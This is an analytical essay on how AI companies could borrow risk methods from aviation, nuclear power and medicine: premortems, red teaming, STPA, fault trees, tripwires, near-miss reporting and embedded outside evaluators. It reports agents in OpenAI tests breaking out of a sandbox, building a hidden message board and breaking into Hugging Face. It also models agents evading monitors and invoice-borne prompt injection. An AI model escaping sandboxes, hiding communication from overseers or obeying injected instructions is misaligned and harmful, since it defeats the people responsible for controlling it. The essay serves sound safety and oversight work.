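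Two other experiments measured outcomes more relevant to an AI company. In one, which Collins also describes, Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six. Each team learned either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming, then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. The plan was based on a real project whose planners had missed some serious risks. Premortem teams found more risks that a panel of experts judged both creative and plausible, and they were better at finding the risks the real planners had missed. This is fairly direct evidence that premortems help teams overlook fewer risks, although it comes from only about 20 teams.

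In *Improving Planning*, Peabody (2017) measured how well people carried out their plans. Teams drawn from 52 army cadets completed six timed field exercises, half with a premortem and half with the standard military review. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls, fixated less and took no longer. The premortem also produced more reasons for failure than imagining the worst case did in one experiment, but not in another.

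*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports the least encouraging results, from four studies in which 2,345 participants predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made them less confident, but also led them to blame more of the failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. They did no more than the comparison groups to improve their results. Participants worked alone on personal goals, so a company's staff may behave differently. Still, an AI company's premortem could easily yield a long list of reckless users and hostile hackers and little about the company's own decisions. A leader could counter this by asking everyone for at least one cause that the people in the room control.

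Secrecy is another difficulty with premortems. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) ran them in government quietly and without a written record, partly because a leak could undermine support for the plan. An AI company that fears lawsuits has a similar reason to keep no record. Outsiders could then think the company had overlooked a risk that it had considered but not acted on.

### A premortem on the release of an AI agent

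Suppose a company plans to release an AI agent that reads invoices, emails suppliers and makes payments of up to $5,000. (The company and its figures are invented.) The agent has passed its tests, and all 20,000 business customers will get it on the same day. The leader tells the team that six months have passed, customers have lost $40 million and the company has withdrawn the product. The team members write alone for ten minutes and then read out their reasons:

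| Reason for the failure | Raised by | What the original plan did about it |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters hid instructions in invoices, and the agent obeyed them | Security engineer | Extensive tests |
| The agent negotiated with suppliers' AI agents and fell into a loop of duplicate payments | Customer support worker | Nothing |
| An engineer saw the alert on a Saturday but had no authority to switch off a customer's agent | On-call engineer | Nothing |
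| Sales staff encouraged customers to raise the payment limit | Sales manager | A warning in the manual |

The company had already listed fraud, so the exercise added little there. The company had omitted the payment loop because it had tested its agent with people and documents but never with another agent. In the case the on-call engineer described, the company would have noticed the problem but let it continue.

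To decide whether the payment loop justifies a delay, the team estimates a 2% chance that it will lose the company $40 million, an expected loss of $800,000. A six-week trial with 200 customers would cost $300,000 in lost profit and would probably expose the problem three times out of four, reducing the expected loss by $600,000. The company therefore replaces the full release with a trial. It also lets on-call engineers suspend any agent without asking permission.

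At a 0.5% chance, the trial would save only $150,000 and would not be worth its cost. The premortem revealed the danger, but the decision also depended on the danger's probability, which a premortem could not provide.

### Scenario planning and horizon scanning

Scenario planning tests a plan against different conditions it might face. Planners list the forces that could affect a decision, choose the two most important and uncertain, and write a story about each combination of their possible outcomes. An AI regulator might combine fast or slow progress with open or closed models, giving four possible futures. It would then check how its rules would work in each future and decide which early signs of each to watch for.

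The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous. In the early 1970s its planners described a future in which oil-producing countries sharply raised prices, and admirers credit the exercise with helping Shell react quickly when this happened in 1973. That is one success, and nobody has counted the companies whose scenarios were useless. In research for a 2005 book, Tetlock found that experts who worked through many scenarios could give them probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Support theory predicts this, so planners should use scenarios to find dangers and estimate the probabilities some other way.

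Horizon scanning is a search for the first signs of a development. A team searches research papers, patents, news and incident reports, discards what is already well known, and ranks the rest by likely importance. An annual conservation scan led by the zoologist William Sutherland included microplastic pollution among its 15 topics for 2010, before most people had heard of it. But a scan that names 15 topics every year will probably include some that become important, so its successes are weak evidence that it works unless someone also counts the false alarms and the developments it missed.

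A good scan in early 2025 could have found the weak rules on AI companies' internal tests, because outside critics had already described them. The scan would have helped only if a company or regulator had acted on its findings.

### Open-ended red teaming

In AI, a red team is a group that tries to make a model do something harmful. If the developer gives the team a list of harms, the exercise measures how easily the team can make the model cause them. In an open-ended exercise, the team also decides what to look for, so it may find harms that nobody listed.

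OpenAI describes its work with outside laboratories as open-ended because the laboratories use their own methods. But each one assesses a particular capability, so the work is less likely to reveal unexpected risks than the term suggests. Anthropic, quoted by VentureBeat, argued in 2025 that companies should share what they learn from testing because no single team can try every useful test. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, call for fast, broad screening for unknown risks before a model's release. They also want red teams to test several agents working together, which caused trouble at OpenAI.

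Two red teams working separately can estimate how much they have both missed. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If one team finds *a* kinds of dangerous behaviour, the other finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is

*a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose one team finds 20 and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The estimated total is 30, and together they have found 25, so about five remain. If they had only three in common, the estimate would be 100, and they would have missed about 68.

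The estimate is probably too low for AI, because both teams will tend to find the easy problems and miss the hard ones. A large overlap between their findings is therefore only mildly reassuring, though a small one is a clear warning. Even so, this would give companies some evidence about the chance that they have missed a dangerous ability, which is the number Collman and colleagues want from them.

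### Unsafe interactions

A system can fail even when every part works as its designers intended. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, most probably because the jolt of its unfolding legs triggered a false touchdown signal. The software responded as programmed and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such problems in advance. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could cause them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including managers as well as software, and what information each controller receives. For every control action, they consider four ways it could be unsafe, and they work out what might cause each. The table below applies this to the decision to stop a test of AI agents:

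| How the action can be unsafe | Applied to stopping a test | What happened at OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | Staff see agents breaking rules and let them continue | On June 27, on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| Taking it causes harm | A shutdown destroys evidence of what the agents were doing | Repairs after the July 4–5 outage erased the agents' message board |
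| It comes too late | The agents have already broken out | OpenAI stopped the tests on July 19–20, a week after the break-in |
| It ends too soon | Tests resume before anyone understands the problem | Tests resumed on July 7, and the agents had a new message board by July 8 |

A team could have written the middle column before the first test, without the hindsight that makes the last column easy to fill in. The control diagram might also have shown that leaders who could stop tests had no reliable way to learn what on-call staff knew.

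Leveson reports that STPA has found the hazards that older methods identified as well as others they missed, often involving software or human decisions. Most of the comparisons are case studies, many by people who already favour STPA, and they count hazards rather than accidents.

### Fault trees and event trees

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of dangers that analysts have already listed. It uses fault trees, in which analysts start with an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree works forwards from an initial event through the safeguards that might stop it. Fault trees with missing branches have misled students and mechanics.

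Suppose agents in a company's tests try to leave their sandbox 50 times a year. The network block fails in 1% of these attempts. Monitors miss 20% of the agents that get through, and when the monitors do raise an alert, staff fail to stop the agent 30% of the time. The expected number of break-ins a year is

50 × 0.01 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.22

That is about a 20% chance of at least one. In this invented case, perfect monitors would cut the figure to 0.15 and staff who always acted on alerts would cut it to 0.10, so the company would gain more from getting staff to act than from improving detection.

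Kroll and colleagues warn that safeguards may not fail independently. An agent skilled enough to get past the network block, for example, is probably also good at avoiding monitors. If the monitors miss 80% of such agents, the expected number of break-ins almost doubles, to 0.43.

Nuclear power has the longest record with these methods. In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. It also drew attention to small leaks and operator errors, while regulators worried mostly about large pipes bursting. The accident at Three Mile Island four years later involved a small leak and operator errors.

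However, the study's probability looks too low. By the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's reactors had operated for a combined 14,500 years or so. The study's rate implies about 0.7 core-melt accidents over that period, but there were at least three (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima). The comparison is somewhat unfair because the study covered two American designs, and Chernobyl's was very different.

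*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and three co-authors, proposes that assessors work systematically through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and opportunities to act, trace how each could lead to harm, and use reference scales to keep their estimates consistent. This makes an estimate easier to criticise, but the numbers still come largely from judgment, because a newly released model has almost no operating record. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, can look up how often a type of valve sticks.

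### Tripwires

A tripwire is a measurable condition that an organisation sets in advance, along with the action it will take if the condition is met. Its main advantage is that people choose the action before they face the full pressure to carry on.

Medical researchers routinely use tripwires. In 2002 an American trial of hormone therapy in more than 16,000 women stopped about three years early. An independent board had recommended stopping it because breast cancer cases had crossed a limit the researchers set beforehand.

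A badly designed tripwire can make matters worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped stock trading for the rest of the day if the market fell 7%. The market hit that limit twice in the first four days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, and regulators suspended the rule. An AI developer close to a limit could similarly adjust a model or a test to stay just below it.

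Companies also have to allow for progress between tests. If the length of task that a model can complete doubles every four months, and a company tests that often, a model just under the limit could be at twice the limit by the next test. The company should therefore set the limit no higher than half the level it considers dangerous, and lower still if the test is imprecise.

A company can also change a voluntary tripwire. In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including tests to warn that a model was approaching it, before reaching the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that this promise was no longer in the policy when Anthropic released its first third-level model in May 2025. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had publicly described its changes. It later added that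 the new policy set capability thresholds for the fourth level, though the policy still lacked the detailed warning tests.

Revising the plan may have been reasonable, because Anthropic had learned a lot since 2023. But a limit gives weak protection against commercial pressure if a company that is approaching the limit can redefine it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing after severe alerts is simpler, and outsiders with access to the logs could check whether staff follow it.

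### Near-miss reporting

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning those at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then started a programme for reporting near misses, but many pilots distrusted an agency that could punish them. NASA took over in 1976 as a neutral party. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) analyses reports, removes names from them and sends out alerts. The FAA generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they report within ten days, unless a crime or an accident was involved.

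The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received more than two million reports and prompted many corrections to charts, procedures and equipment. Fatal airline accidents have become much rarer in the United States since the 1970s, but training and cockpit warning systems also improved, so nobody can say how much of the decline is due to ASRS. The reports also cannot show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

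AI companies have many near misses to report, but they may write fewer incident reports if they expect those reports to become evidence against them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

Employees may also hesitate to pass on bad news. Zvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, their former colleagues may now be more cautious.

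An AI version of the Aviation Safety Reporting System would need a neutral organisation to collect reports and some legal protection for the people who submit them. The protection would have to be limited, as it is in aviation, or companies could use it to avoid responsibility for serious negligence.

### Independent investigators and safety staff

In 1975 the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, became fully independent of the transport department, which regulated airlines. The board cannot issue rules, but by its own count, recipients adopt about four-fifths of its recommendations. In July 2026, METR outlined what outside investigators of misbehaving AI agents should find out and what access they might need.

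Safety staff inside a company need similar independence. They should report to someone other than the manager whose product they may delay, and at least one of them needs the power to stop work.

It is hard to decide who should be able to pause a test. In an introduction to safety research for forecasters, Nathaniel Cooke explains that Charles Perrow recommended decentralised control for complex systems, so that operators can deal with small failures immediately, and central control for tightly coupled ones. Thousands of agents running in a shared computing environment form a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, so the two recommendations conflict. One compromise would be to let anyone on call pause a test but allow only senior staff to restart it.

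Cooke also describes research on "high-reliability organisations", such as air traffic control systems, which tend to defer to expertise and actively look for problems. Researchers mostly studied them because they were already safe, so it is uncertain whether copying their habits would make another organisation safer. Adding safeguards can increase risk by making a system more complex or encouraging managers to work faster.

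### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies used to give outside evaluators little direct access. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, the only non-public evidence it had was documents, written answers and interviews that Anthropic supplied. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, but METR needed their approval to disclose non-public information.

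In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can observe a model during training, talk to staff, check whether the company keeps its commitments and identify what it has overlooked. They could therefore help with omission as well as inaction.

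METR has the broadest access so far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement on October 15, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives its main terms. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague.

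A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose limits are clearest, from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Zvi's account:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
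|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
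| What OpenAI or Anthropic can remove | Information in narrow, predefined categories | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

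METR's terms are exceptional even at Anthropic. The nonprofit SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI's arrangements are much more limited than its promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that none of the assessors can read what employees tell one another on OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI approved. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Zvi welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own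 safety practices.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is particularly serious because companies test their newest models internally before anyone else sees them. Transluce will send its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority may learn of a problem, but other companies with the same problem would not hear about it.

Evaluators with METR's access at Anthropic might well have heard about the agents' message board from the staff who discovered it. Under OpenAI's current terms, an assessor assigned to other models or tests would probably have missed it. Both companies' announced terms cover what evaluators can see and publish, but do not mention any power to stop a test.

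Independence also depends on who pays and chooses the evaluator. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic and OpenAI can choose their evaluators, whereas regulators choose a bank's examiners. Anthropic is also paying Accenture to evaluate it, although *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace.

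Publication rights were in dispute until recently. Two people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

Even with full access, evaluators would have far more material than they could read. In the Hugging Face investigation, evaluators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

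### What AI lacks that aviation has

Airlines learn from near misses because they get frequent feedback from flights that are broadly similar. AI companies also get frequent feedback on small failures because they run so many agents. Near-miss reporting should therefore work well for sandbox escapes, stolen passwords and unauthorised payments. It will be less informative about engineered pandemics or a permanent loss of control, where small incidents may be rare or may not resemble the disaster.

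Methods that depend on failure rates also need a system that stays mostly the same. A reactor can run for decades with the same basic design, but an AI company may replace a model within months, and the new model may defeat a safeguard that stopped the old one. Probabilistic risk assessment is most useful for the parts of an AI system that change slowly, such as network controls, payment limits and on-call procedures. STPA doesn't need failure rates, but it needs an accurate diagram of the system, and OpenAI's agents created a channel between themselves that no designer had drawn. Premortems and open-ended red teaming depend least on the system staying the same, and a company can repeat them for every model.

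All of these methods require somebody with the authority to stop work, and AI is furthest behind in this respect. Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, and the board overseeing a medical trial has a recognised role in ending it. At AI companies, that authority mostly belongs to executives who also want to release the product. Bengio and colleagues conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. Giving on-call staff and outside evaluators the power to pause a test would require no scientific advance, although companies would have to accept some costly false alarms.
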